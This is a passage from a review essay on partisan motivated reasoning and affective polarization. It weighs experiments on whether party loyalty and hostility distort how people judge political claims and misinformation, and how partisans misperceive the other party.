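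Yet many of the same people misread a table in a way that had nothing to do with party. The table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza had a dry cough. Averaged over both versions of the table, 86% of participants answered that the cough was more common with COVID-19, although this was correct in only one version, apparently because they relied on what they had heard about the disease. The result shows that a shared belief can strongly influence how people read data even when nobody has a side to defend.

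Other work counts against the idea that better reasoners are more biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports that people interpreted invented climate data in line with their attitudes, but that more numerate people were better at telling the results of two studies apart. It was unclear whether numeracy changed how much people's attitudes affected their interpretations. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?*, compared people's revised political beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires, and found that those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to that standard.

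### Sensitivity and threshold

A person can believe a false claim because they can't tell true claims from false ones, or because they accept nearly anything that suits them. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, separates these two causes. Gawronski, Ng and Luke apply it to political claims in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*.

The calculation needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a person accepts as true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that they accept. Researchers convert each into a z-score, its position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. They then calculate

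sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling true from false. A higher c means that a claim has to seem more plausible before they accept it. Here is an invented reader who judges claims that favor their party and claims that count against it:

| Claims | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
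|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Uncongenial | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

If half the claims of each type are true, this reader judges 67% of each type correctly. The gap between the shares of true and false claims accepted, a simple measure of truth discernment, is 34 points in both rows. A researcher who looked only at accuracy or discernment would find no bias. But the reader believes half of the falsehoods that favor their party and rejects half of the truths that don't. Partisan bias appears in the difference between the reader's thresholds for accepting the two types of claim.

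In four experiments with 2,423 participants, Gawronski and colleagues found that people could tell true political claims from false ones to a considerable extent, but had a much lower threshold for accepting claims that suited their politics. People's ability to tell true from false was unrelated to how biased they were. Whether they said they would share a claim online depended heavily on its politics and little on its truth. The experiments gave no sources for the claims, so distrust of particular news outlets cannot explain the bias.

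These results don't separate hostility toward the other party from loyalty to one's own. Gawronski and colleagues count both praise of a person's own party and criticism of the other party as congenial, so a loyal partisan with no ill feeling toward the other party could show the same bias as a contemptuous one.

A difference in thresholds doesn't prove a motive either, because prior knowledge could also produce it. Ann has more reason than Ben to expect reports that the gun law worked to be true, so she should accept one on weaker evidence. Real Democrats and Republicans have spent years reading different things, and each group may know more facts that favor its own side. To find out whether loyalty alone can change the threshold, researchers need to study people who belong to a side but have no history with it.

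### Loyalty by random assignment

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, created such people in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took what Hubeny called a "phony personality test". It supposedly showed where they belonged, but the researchers assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements favored Spain, such as that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favored Greece.

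Because people were randomly assigned to teams, Team Spain should have known no more about Spain, on average, than Team Greece, and Hubeny and colleagues found no difference in prior knowledge. People still had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favored their own team than for accepting statements that favored the other team.

This is hard to explain without a motive. Ann and Ben disagreed because they started from different beliefs, but these two groups started from the same beliefs and differed only in which team they had just joined. A defender of the Bayesian view could suggest that people treated the personality test as information. Someone who thinks well of themselves and learns that they resemble the Spanish might conclude that the Spanish are probably an accomplished people. But that inference would depend on a flattering view of oneself, which is close to what the motivational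 theory proposes.

The experiments show that loyalty can produce partisan bias, but not how much of real partisans' bias it explains. Democrats and Republicans have older and stronger loyalties than members of Team Spain do, and they also differ in what they know. Both of these could increase their bias.

People randomly assigned to teams showed favoritism even though they had little time to develop contempt for the other team. Nothing in the procedure gave members of Team Spain a reason to despise Greeks, and many had probably never thought about the two countries' rivalry. Partisan bias can therefore arise without contempt, and a biased judgment about a rival group is not evidence that the person despises it. Contempt might still add to a bias that began as loyalty. Testing this requires varying hostility experimentally, as Kim did in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile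 contexts* (2025).

### Trust in uninformative news

A researcher can also study people's existing loyalties, rather than give them new ones, by showing them a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. Thaler (2020) found a way to do this with real political questions in *The Fake News Effect*.

For one question, Thaler told participants that the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. He asked for their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher than their guess, or one that it was lower. The computer randomly chose whether the message came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate the chance that their message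 came from True News.

A participant who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should expect both True News and Fake News to report "higher" half the time, so they can't use the message to work out which source sent it. In the example of Ann and Ben, this amounts to setting p at ½ for everybody. A Democrat may guess 40 and a Republican 70, but Thaler compared the answer with each person's own guess, so neither has more reason than the other to trust the message "higher".

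Participants still trusted messages more when the messages suited them. Thaler analyzed 987 people recruited online in 2018 and left those who rated the two parties equally out of the main comparison. On nine political topics, including immigration, climate change and racial discrimination, the remaining participants rated a message 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News when it favored their party than when it went against it. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. Ratings for messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the country, fell in between, which suggests that people both overtrusted welcome news and undertrusted unwelcome news. A second experiment a year later gave the same result.

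Thaler paid participants for accuracy, so answering insincerely to support their party would have cost them money on average. He also checked whether they had misreported their median guesses or misunderstood the two sources, and concluded that neither was likely to explain the results.

The bias helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. On the political topics, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, because their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they preferred. A Democrat who wants the murder rate to be low, for example, has probably guessed too low already. True News will then report that the answer is higher, and only Fake News will report that it is lower still, as the Democrat hopes. Thaler also let half of the participants revise their guesses after reading the message. They moved away from the average guess more often than toward it, so messages that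 contained no information left their guesses further apart.

The bias was larger in people who rated the two parties further apart on a feeling thermometer. That gap is a measure of affective polarization, so the result links feelings toward the parties to distorted judgment of evidence, with the effect of prior beliefs removed. But Thaler did not manipulate these feelings, so the result doesn't show that they caused the bias. A large gap can come from love of one's own party as well as from dislike of the other.

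A distortion of nine points is modest, and Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how far people moved when they received information about political facts. He called them "cautious Bayesians" because they learned from the evidence but changed their beliefs by only about 73% as much as Bayes' rule required, with a modest bias toward what they already believed.

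### Does it matter what people learn first?

Thaler's messages are unlike anything in a newspaper. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, so they based it on the order in which people receive that information.

Suppose a voter thinks a proposal is as likely to be good as bad. An endorsement from politicians they trust triples the odds that it is good, and a sound argument for it doubles them. Bayes' rule multiplies the two effects, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. The order in which the voter learns these things should not matter, but it could if the voter is motivated to reach a particular conclusion. A Republican who already knows that Republicans support a measure may dismiss an argument against it. If they read the argument first, they don't yet know which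 conclusion to want.

In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties. By choosing which politicians to mention, they could vary the apparent party line without lying. For example, they could show Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting with two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, either before or after they saw the politicians.

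The results resembled those that researchers have often attributed to motivated reasoning. When a participant's own party appeared to support a measure and the other party to oppose it, the participant's stated chance of voting for it was about 12 percentage points higher than in the reverse case. Switching from an argument against the measure to one in favor added only 5 or 6 points. People also rated arguments about 10 points higher out of 100 when the arguments matched their initial opinion. But seeing the endorsement first did not detectably increase its effect on how people finally said they would vote, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about one point. Little and Nunnari consider the large effect of party endorsements consistent with people sincerely thinking that their party tends to support good policies.

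They then ran a second experiment in which another 1,500 people had to write an argument about each measure and could earn a bonus if it was persuasive. The researchers randomly chose which side each person would argue, and whether the person learned this before or after reading four short pieces of information. They did not mention parties this time.

This time, it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading. Among those who learned it afterward, people assigned to argue for a measure ended up about 7 points more willing to vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. Writing an argument changed people's opinions by itself, and knowing which argument they would write apparently changed how they read. Little and Nunnari expected people to remember the facts that helped their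 case better than those that hurt it, but found no clear evidence of this.

The first experiment is strong evidence about party labels on unfamiliar proposals. It is weaker evidence about disputes in which the parties have long been entrenched, because Little and Nunnari had to choose measures that divided opinion within both parties. They also acknowledge that the test would not detect a motive that had already shaped people's opinions but did not affect how they took in new information.

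These limits may help reconcile the study with the others. Thaler's questions covered matters on which each party already favored an answer, and the statements about Spain and Greece directly flattered one team. A ranked-choice voting proposal has neither feature, even with a party's name attached to it. People may reason with a motive when a fact reflects on their group or they have a case to make, and otherwise use their party's position as a shortcut. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying both conditions in the same experiment.

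### Partisans as press secretaries

In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams defends the motivational view but agrees with its critics that several familiar arguments for it fail. For example, Americans' beliefs about abortion help predict their beliefs about climate change, though the two subjects have no obvious connection. Many writers infer that people adopt these beliefs together out of loyalty, but Williams replies that they might get them from the people and news sources they happen to know. Partisans also prefer news from their own side, but a person looking for the truth could do the same if they thought people who shared their values were less likely to deceive them.

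Williams thinks the debate has stalled because nobody has explained well enough why attachment to a group should motivate people to believe particular things. He argues that people who support a party want to advance its interests, and that this unconsciously turns them into "partisan press secretaries". A press secretary looks for the best available case for the government and the weak points in the case against it, rather than investigating whether the government is right. Williams argues that this explains a wide range of findings better than theories without motives do. He applies it mainly to the minority of citizens who are highly engaged in politics, since many others have few settled political beliefs to defend.

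Little and Nunnari's second experiment supports the central part of this theory. People who had to act as advocates also interpreted what they read as advocates would, and the design rules out the Bayesian explanation that critics usually offer. But their first experiment counts against the idea that party loyalty puts people in this role automatically. The party's position affected participants' final opinions no more when they learned it first than when they learned it last, and participants with a strong attachment to their party behaved much like those with a weak one. Those who learned the position first did rate arguments that agreed with it somewhat higher than arguments that clashed with it, but this could reflect sincere trust in the party. The advocates in the second experiment had instructions and a possible bonus, while Williams's theory requires partisans to take on the role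 without either.

He could answer that partisans have nothing to defend in an online survey about an obscure ballot measure, and Thaler's results suggest that they do need less prompting on subjects their party cares about. Together with the results from random teams, those results rule out the critics' strongest claim, that differences in knowledge and trust explain everything. But such differences could still explain most of the disagreement between real parties. On COVID-19, for instance, Maguire and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and colleagues in which Americans' skepticism about the disease was strongly correlated with the news outlets they preferred. People who get their news from different outlets can disagree about a virus even if they are all trying to get it right.

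## Does hostility toward another group cause false beliefs?

In Thaler's experiments, people who rated the two American parties further apart were also more biased toward messages that suited their own party. Several surveys have also linked hostility to false beliefs or to sharing false news. These links don't show whether hostility is the cause, so some researchers have tried to raise or lower it in experiments, with conflicting results.

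### What the surveys can rule out

Garrett, Long and Jeong (2019) used a panel study, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (Rekker and Harteveld, 2022) reports their finding that partisan media increased American voters' misperceptions, partly by increasing their affective polarization. Repeated interviews can help show which of two things changed first, but they can't rule out that something else changed between interviews and affected both. For example, a voter who joins a partisan club during a campaign might pick up new dislikes and rumors there, and also start watching the club's favorite channel.

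Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter activity and found that Americans who hated their political opponents shared more political fake news. They concluded that partisans share news that suits their views mainly out of hostility toward the other party, and care more about whether it is useful than whether it is reliable. Observing what people actually shared is a strength, since people may not report their own habits accurately. But people can share a story without believing it, and the most hostile users may also follow politics most closely and see the most fake news.

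Rekker and Harteveld studied about 4,500 Dutch voters after the 2021 parliamentary election. They asked how many times as much the richest tenth of households earned as the poorest tenth (the correct answer was about 7), what share of the population were immigrants or their children (25%), and how likely it was that human activity was the main cause of climate change (95 to 100%, according to the UN's climate panel). Voters also used a feeling thermometer to rate people who disagreed with them about each issue. For immigration, the disagreement was about whether immigrants should adopt Dutch culture.

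On climate change, incomes and immigration, the voters who felt coldest toward their opponents held the beliefs that best fitted their own politics. The pattern was strong only for climate change. For the other two issues, it was statistically significant only under a lenient, one-sided test.

The climate results also show that hostility doesn't always go with error, since the most hostile supporters of climate measures were closest to the scientific consensus, while the most hostile opponents of them were furthest from it. Among voters who gave their opponents a fairly mild 58 degrees, the regression implies that those most opposed to climate measures put the chance of a human cause at 52%, and those most in favor put it at 82%. Among voters who gave their opponents 6 degrees, the figures are 28% and 96%.

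Rekker and Harteveld asked people about their hostility and their factual beliefs only once, so they could not tell which came first. They point out that disagreement about facts may also cause hostility.

Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, dealt with the problem of order by asking about an issue that did not yet exist when they measured hostility. In July 2019 they asked Americans how much they disliked and distrusted the other party. In April 2020 they interviewed many of the same people again about COVID-19, randomly choosing whether to ask each person about President Trump's response to the pandemic or that of "the United States". The table gives the ratings, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), that their model predicts for the least and most hostile partisans.

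| | Trump's response | The United States' response |
|---|---|---|
| Least hostile Democrats | 1.96 | 2.42 |
| Most hostile Democrats | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Least hostile Republicans | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| Most hostile Republicans | 3.14 | 3.11 |

The least hostile partisans rated President Trump and the country differently, while the most hostile rated them nearly the same. Hostility predicted ratings of Trump about 70% as strongly as it predicted ratings of the country. Druckman and colleagues had expected it to matter only for the country, because they thought everyone already judged Trump along party lines.

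People reported their hostility in 2019, so arguments about the pandemic cannot have caused it. But hostile partisans may already have differed from others in ideology or in where they got their news, and either could have shaped their reaction to the virus. The researchers checked one alternative, how strongly people identified with their own party, and it did not produce the same pattern. They call the effect of hostility causal, which is too strong a claim because they measured hostility early but did not assign it. The questions also concerned matters of opinion, such as whether the country should have prepared better, so the answers were not true or false.

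### Writing down what you dislike

Kim did assign hostility in the second of the two studies in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*. The first study tested the effect of evidence without it. In May 2016, 1,514 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read either a placebo text or an article about the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law known as Obamacare. Each article argued that the law was either slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs, and offered either strong or weak evidence.

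Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the position of the articles they read. On average, the articles brought the two parties' attitudes to the law about 4 percentage points closer together. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence. Kunda's theory suggests that weak evidence should be easier to explain away, but partisans were no more selective about it than about strong evidence. Most of the effects had faded after 80 and 160 days, and people had forgotten welcome facts as readily as unwelcome ones.

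In August 2018, Kim recruited 4,506 people for the second study. Some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others wrote about why they preferred their party and disliked the other one. The writing tasks left affective polarization 6 to 7 degrees higher in the second group than in the first, a difference about half as large as the rise in affective polarization in the United States over three decades.

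Participants then read a text about the Greek debt crisis or an article for or against the health-care law. Each article had a civil version and a version that made the same points but added insults aimed at the other side. The insulting article in favor of the law called the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable" and Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim used participants who had criticized their own party and then read a civil article as the baseline. Kim counted a context as hostile if it included the other writing task, the insults, or both.

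| Effect on attitudes to the law, in percentage points | Baseline | Hostile contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward congenial information | 4 | 7 |
| Shift toward uncongenial information | 6 | 3 |
| Change in the gap between the parties | −2 | +5 |

Both changes in the first two rows were statistically significant. Reading the same article moved Democrats and Republicans further apart in the hostile contexts but not in the baseline. The comparison is noisier when split by party, article and context. Eleven of the twelve differences went in the expected direction, but only four were significant.

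In the most striking case, a civil article in favor of the law moved Republicans 6 points toward it if they had just criticized their own party, but not at all if they had just written about what they disliked in the Democrats. Beliefs about whether the law controlled costs changed in much the same way as attitudes. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to unwelcome information. Real participants' responses came close to the simulated ones in the baseline but not in the hostile contexts.

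Because Kim assigned the writing tasks at random, the two groups should have started with the same knowledge and values, so this design avoids the Bayesian objection. The effect of the insults is harder to interpret, because even a reader with no motive to reject an article might distrust its claims about health costs if its author calls opponents idiotic. But the Republicans who ignored the civil article can't have been reacting to its tone.

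Still, there was no neutral writing task. Criticizing your own party could account for some of the difference by making you more open to the other side. Kim responds that people in the first study, who did neither task, behaved like those in the baseline. This is reassuring, but the two studies were two years apart, with different articles and a different president. The hostile task also asked people why they preferred their own party, so it may have strengthened loyalty as well as dislike.

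The larger problem is that people can resist information without believing anything false. Kim based the strong articles on real research findings, some favorable to the law and some not. Readers who dismissed one of these articles learned less than they could have, but Kim had no correct answer to show that their final views were wrong. Kim also did not follow up with participants, so the wider gap between the parties may have lasted only as long as the survey.

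### A generous opponent

In *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026) tried instead to make people less hostile. In May 2021 they had Americans play a trust game. One player receives money and can send some of it to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to give back. All the participants took the second role and thought the first player was a member of the other party. In fact, a computer program sent each of them either $8 in both rounds or nothing in both rounds, and gave the participant's party as a reason.

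Afterward, participants rated how likely they were to share true and false headlines, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). The main analysis covers 785 people who used Facebook or Twitter and shared political news. Their affective polarization was 4.7 degrees lower with a generous partner than with a stingy one when they rated ordinary partisans, and 5.1 degrees lower when they rated politicians.

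Before seeing the headlines, half of the participants also received an accuracy prompt, a brief reminder to think about whether something is true. Here, they judged the accuracy of one headline. Accuracy prompts are based on the theory that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment, even if they could recognize the story as false. This theory competes with Osmundsen and colleagues' explanation that people share false news because it hurts the other party.

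| Effect on intended sharing (6-point scale) | True news | False news | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rather than stingy partner | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy prompt | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

Truth discernment here means willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones. The generous partner had no significant effect in any column. The accuracy prompt improved discernment by a small but significant amount, and it worked about equally well with either partner.

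But when Anderson and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests they had run, no treatment effect remained significant, including that of the accuracy prompt. Researchers make this adjustment because if they test twenty effects that don't exist, they should expect about one to look significant at the usual threshold. The prompt also didn't improve discernment in a broader sample, which was closer to the one the team had originally planned to analyze and included people who don't share political news. Earlier experiments by Pennycook and Rand are better evidence for accuracy prompts than this one.

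If the prompt works, it seems to do so without changing what people care about, since it had no measurable effect on how important participants said accuracy was when they shared news. Its apparent benefit was largest, at 0.32 points, among the third of participants who scored lowest on "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the political system. It had no measurable benefit among the third who scored highest.

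The result for hostility also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The game changed feelings by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and a full standard deviation is about 31 degrees. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on discernment is about −0.14 to 0.12 points. If the effect grows in proportion to the change in feeling, removing a full standard deviation of affective polarization could improve discernment by up to 0.8 points or worsen it by up to 0.9. By comparison, participants were only about 1 point more willing to share headlines that suited their party than headlines that didn't.

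The limit is lower for false news alone, because participants with a generous partner were, if anything, more willing to share it. On the same assumption, removing a full standard deviation would reduce false news sharing by at most about 0.3 points.

Partisan bias can also change while truth discernment stays the same, as in the earlier signal detection example. When Anderson and colleagues separated the headlines by party, the generous partner made people 0.22 points more willing to share falsehoods that suited the other side, but hardly changed their willingness to share falsehoods that suited their own. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, and the 0.22-point increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the pattern is real, participants became a little more even-handed about falsehoods without becoming more careful.

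### Jenke's mediation claim

Jenke (2024), in *Affective Polarization and Misinformation Belief*, concludes that affective polarization causes people to believe misinformation. In two American election surveys from 2020, more polarized people were more likely to believe misinformation that suited their party and less likely to believe misinformation that suited the other. The relationship held among both Democrats and Republicans, and neither strength of partisanship nor extreme ideology explained it. It was stronger among people who knew more about politics. To show that the relationship was causal, Jenke ran an experiment based on the trust game.

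The conclusion depends on mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the treatment is the game and the intermediate variable is affective polarization. In the simplest version,

total effect = (a × b) + c

where a is the effect of the game on affective polarization, b is the effect of affective polarization on belief, and c is whatever the game does to belief by other routes. The mediated effect is a × b.

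Random assignment gives a good estimate of *a*, because the two groups differ only in which partner they met. It doesn't give a good estimate of *b*, because people arrive with different levels of hostility for reasons the experimenter doesn't control, and those reasons may also affect their beliefs.

Suppose that half the participants watch a lot of partisan news, have an affective polarization of 80 degrees and believe six out of ten false claims. The other half watch none, have an affective polarization of 40 degrees and believe two. Suppose also that the news causes the whole difference in belief and hostility has no effect. The data will still show one more false belief for every 10 degrees of affective polarization, so b appears to be 0.1 per degree. If a pleasant game lowers everyone's affective polarization by 10 degrees, a × b is −1. A researcher could then report that the game removed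 one false belief per person by reducing hostility, although everyone believes exactly what they did before. Because the total effect is zero, the analysis would have to set c at +1, as if the game had also added one false belief per person in some other way.

To interpret a × b causally, researchers have to assume that among people who received the same treatment and have the same measured background, the level of the intermediate variable is as good as random. Statisticians call this assumption, combined with random assignment of the treatment, sequential ignorability. Controlling for news habits would fix the problem in the example above, but no survey measures everything that might make a person both hostile and misinformed. Garrett, Long and Jeong's finding about partisan media needs a similar assumption, and exposure to those media wasn't randomly assigned either.

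Anderson and colleagues raise two objections to Jenke's conclusion. First, by Jenke's own calculations, it holds only if violations of the assumption are no more than "moderate", and they think it highly likely that unmeasured factors strongly influence both hostility and belief. Second, they reanalyzed Jenke's data and found that the treatment itself had no detectable effect on belief in misinformation.

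The second objection is serious but not decisive. A game that changes hostility slightly should change belief only very slightly, and an experiment may miss so small a difference. But random assignment helps rule out other explanations only for a difference between the groups. If Jenke's experiment finds no such difference in belief, it adds little to the correlations in the surveys.

### Unemployment, COVID-19 deaths and unrelated anger

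*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) used a longer, three-round trust game. It changed feelings by 14.3 degrees toward ordinary partisans and 9.8 toward politicians, far more than Anderson and colleagues' version did. After the game, the researchers reminded participants that Trump had been president for the past four years and asked them to estimate the unemployment rate and the number of people who had died of COVID-19.

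These questions have known answers, and partisans could easily have answered them in ways that flattered or blamed the president. Broockman and colleagues concluded that the game did not affect such perceptions. Rekker and Harteveld mention that Democrats whom the experiment had made more polarized did give higher estimates of unemployment under Trump, but they caution that this exception did not appear consistently.

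Of the experiments so far, this one most directly tests whether hostility changes factual beliefs, and it found almost no effect. But participants answered from what they already knew or guessed, without reading anything new, so the experiment may have missed any effect of hostility on how people take in evidence. Kim's results fit this interpretation, because the writing tasks did not detectably change opinions of the health-care law among people who then read about Greece.

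Anger about something unrelated to politics doesn't seem to affect false beliefs either. In two of the experiments in *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* (Yu, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2021), 1,165 Americans and 1,055 Poles did writing tasks designed to make them angry, anxious, happy or none of these. Readers who didn't know which task each participant had received confirmed that the texts expressed the intended emotions. Participants then said how far they agreed with conspiracy theories, such as that global warming is a hoax. They also watched a fabricated video (a deepfake) of Trump talking about climate change and judged how real it was.

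None of the emotions affected belief in the conspiracy theories or the video. But they also didn't affect hostility toward political opponents, so the experiments could not test how a change in that hostility would affect belief. They do suggest that a bad mood alone is not enough to increase belief. Yu and colleagues suspect that once people start thinking about their opponents, their existing feelings about those opponents replace whatever they were feeling before.

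### Why the experiments disagree

Kim found an effect where most of the others did not. One possible reason is that Kim measured whether people changed their minds, while Anderson and colleagues measured what people would share. Sharing can depend on more than belief. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, extreme partisans may spread clearly false claims to help their own side or destabilize their opponents. But that would make sharing more sensitive to hostility, and Anderson and colleagues found that it wasn't sensitive to hostility. The distinction also doesn't explain why Broockman and colleagues found no consistent effect on factual estimates.

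Another difference is the direction of the change. According to the summary of Broockman and colleagues' work, their game mainly lowered hostility, and raising it might have consequences they did not see. This is plausible, since a few minutes of anger at the other party could make someone dismiss an article, while brief goodwill might not undo habits that took years to form. But nobody has shown that the direction matters. Kim compared two tasks that may have pushed people in opposite directions, so we can't attribute the result to raised hostility alone. A study with a third, neutral group could separate the effects of raising and lowering hostility.

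The weakness of the manipulations does not fully explain the results. Kim's writing tasks produced a difference in affective polarization of 6 or 7 degrees on the thermometer, only slightly more than Anderson and colleagues' game did and about half as much as Broockman and colleagues' game did. If only the size of the change in polarization mattered, Broockman and colleagues should have found the largest effects. Kim had nearly six times as many participants as Anderson and colleagues analyzed, and looked specifically for a difference between congenial and uncongenial information, which a measure of truth discernment can hide.

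The reason for people's hostility may matter more than its strength. Kim's participants listed their complaints about a party and then read about a law the two parties had fought over for years. Participants in the trust games learned that one stranger had been fair or unfair with a few dollars. Both groups might give the other party the same rating afterward, but only Kim's participants would have political grievances fresh in mind while reading.

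The insults could contribute in the same way, by turning an article about health costs into a quarrel between parties. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the dislike task also weakened the effect of a civil article. Druckman and colleagues similarly found that hostile people see the parties even in a question about "the United States". One possible explanation is that hostility interferes while people are taking in information, mostly when they connect that information with the conflict. This fits these experiments reasonably well, but it was proposed after the results were known, and it relies on one positive experiment about one law.

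Most of this work comes from the United States, which may be unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* (2026) describes an experiment in nine democracies in which some participants had to name three things they had in common with their political opponents. This reduced affective polarization by 3 to 10 points, made people less willing to discriminate against opponents, and strengthened their support for democratic principles. The exercise had no effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. The trust games did reduce it, so his explanation can't be quite right, but he has a good case against assuming that American results hold elsewhere. The account of the experiment mentions no test of false beliefs.

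### Was any of this contempt?

None of these experiments isolates contempt. Kim's insults come closest, since "idiotic" and "despicable" are words of contempt. But they express the contempt of the article's supposed writer, and Kim did not ask what readers felt. A Republican who reads that Republicans are idiotic is the target of contempt and may well respond with anger. A Democrat who reads the same sentence might come to share the contempt, or might just enjoy it. The writing task doesn't isolate contempt either, because people who explain why they dislike a party could be describing its cruelty, its stupidity or the threat it poses, all of which appear as a lower thermometer rating.

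The trust game seems even less suited to changing contempt. Someone who sends you nothing because of your party has treated you unfairly, and according to Fischer and Giner-Sorolla, unfair treatment provokes anger. Sending you $8 shows that someone is generous, but not that they are clever or well informed. Since contempt goes mainly with judgments of low competence, a participant could leave the game liking the other party's members more and still think their views on unemployment aren't worth hearing.

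An experiment on contempt would need to change how competent the other party's members appear while keeping their apparent goodwill the same. It would also need to measure contempt and anger separately, and give participants new claims that the researchers know to be true or false. None of the experiments described here does this.

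## What do hostile groups get wrong about each other?

Partisans hold beliefs about each other as well as about matters such as unemployment and health costs. If hostility distorts any beliefs, it should distort the ones about each other. Researchers have measured how accurately people judge who belongs to a rival group, what its members would approve of, how much they hate the other side, and why they fight. Some of the errors are very large, but hostility only partly explains them, and others look much smaller when measured on a different scale.

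### Who belongs to the other party

In March 2015 Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party (*The Parties in our Heads*, 2017). The table compares their average guesses with the true shares, taken from two large surveys.

| Group | True share (%) | Guess by the party's own supporters | Guess by the other party's supporters |
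|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 23.9 | 39.4 | 46.4 |
| Democrats in a labor union | 10.5 | 36.8 | 43.5 |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7 | 24.5 | 35.7 |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 2.2 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
| Republicans aged 65 or older | 21.3 | 38.3 | 44.2 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
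| Republicans who are Southern | 35.7 | 39.7 | 44.4 |

On average, respondents overestimated these shares by 342%, but the average falls to about 160% without the question about high earners.

People were badly wrong about their own party too. Republicans overestimated the share of gay, lesbian and bisexual Democrats by 32 percentage points, but Democrats overestimated it by 23. Even if hostility caused the whole 9-point difference, it would account for less than a third of Republicans' error, and Republicans may have been further off because they know fewer Democrats. The two parties made the same mistake about evangelicals.

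Ahler and Sood think that people estimate how common a trait is among a party's supporters by picturing a typical supporter. A trait seems typical of a group when it is more common there than elsewhere, even if it is rare in both places. For example, just over 2% of Republicans earn over $250,000. If the figure for everyone else were 1%, high earners would be more than twice as common among Republicans, even though about 98% of Republicans earn less. People who followed politics most closely made the largest errors about seven of the eight groups, perhaps because they see these stereotypes most often in the news.

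An experiment with 382 online workers tested whether people believed their own guesses about what share of a party belongs to various groups. Some workers could earn a bonus for each guess within five percentage points of the truth. Others had to make the shares of all the groups in a party add up to 100, and others saw each group's share of the whole population before they answered. None of this made the guesses much more accurate overall. Workers' feelings about a group also did little to predict their guesses, though they should have if people were inflating the numbers to insult a party.

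### What opponents would approve of

The psychologists Curtis Puryear, Emily Kubin and Kurt Gray asked more than 600 Democrats and Republicans about six acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as cheating on a spouse, embezzling money, abusing animals and watching child pornography. Fewer than 5% of either party approved of any of these, but participants guessed that about 23% of their opponents would, they report in Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality*. Participants still guessed too high when the researchers paid them to be accurate.

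Some of this error may have nothing to do with politics, because people tend to overestimate rare things. The online workers in Ahler and Sood's study also overestimated nearly every group's share of the whole population. The political part is the difference between what people guess about their opponents and what they guess about their own side. Still, someone who thinks that almost a quarter of the other party approves of such acts has a reason to avoid its members. Participants who believed their opponents were more immoral also agreed more with statements that likened those opponents to animals, though this was only a correlation.

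### How much the other side hates back

A meta-perception is a belief about what another group thinks or feels about one's own. In 2020, Alex Landry asked Democrats and Republicans how evolved the other side was, using the picture of an ape turning step by step into a man. On a 100-point scale, both sides placed their opponents 20 to 30 points below fully human, but expected their opponents to place them about 60 points below fully human (Simmons, 2022, *Many Americans Don't See Their Political Rivals as People*).

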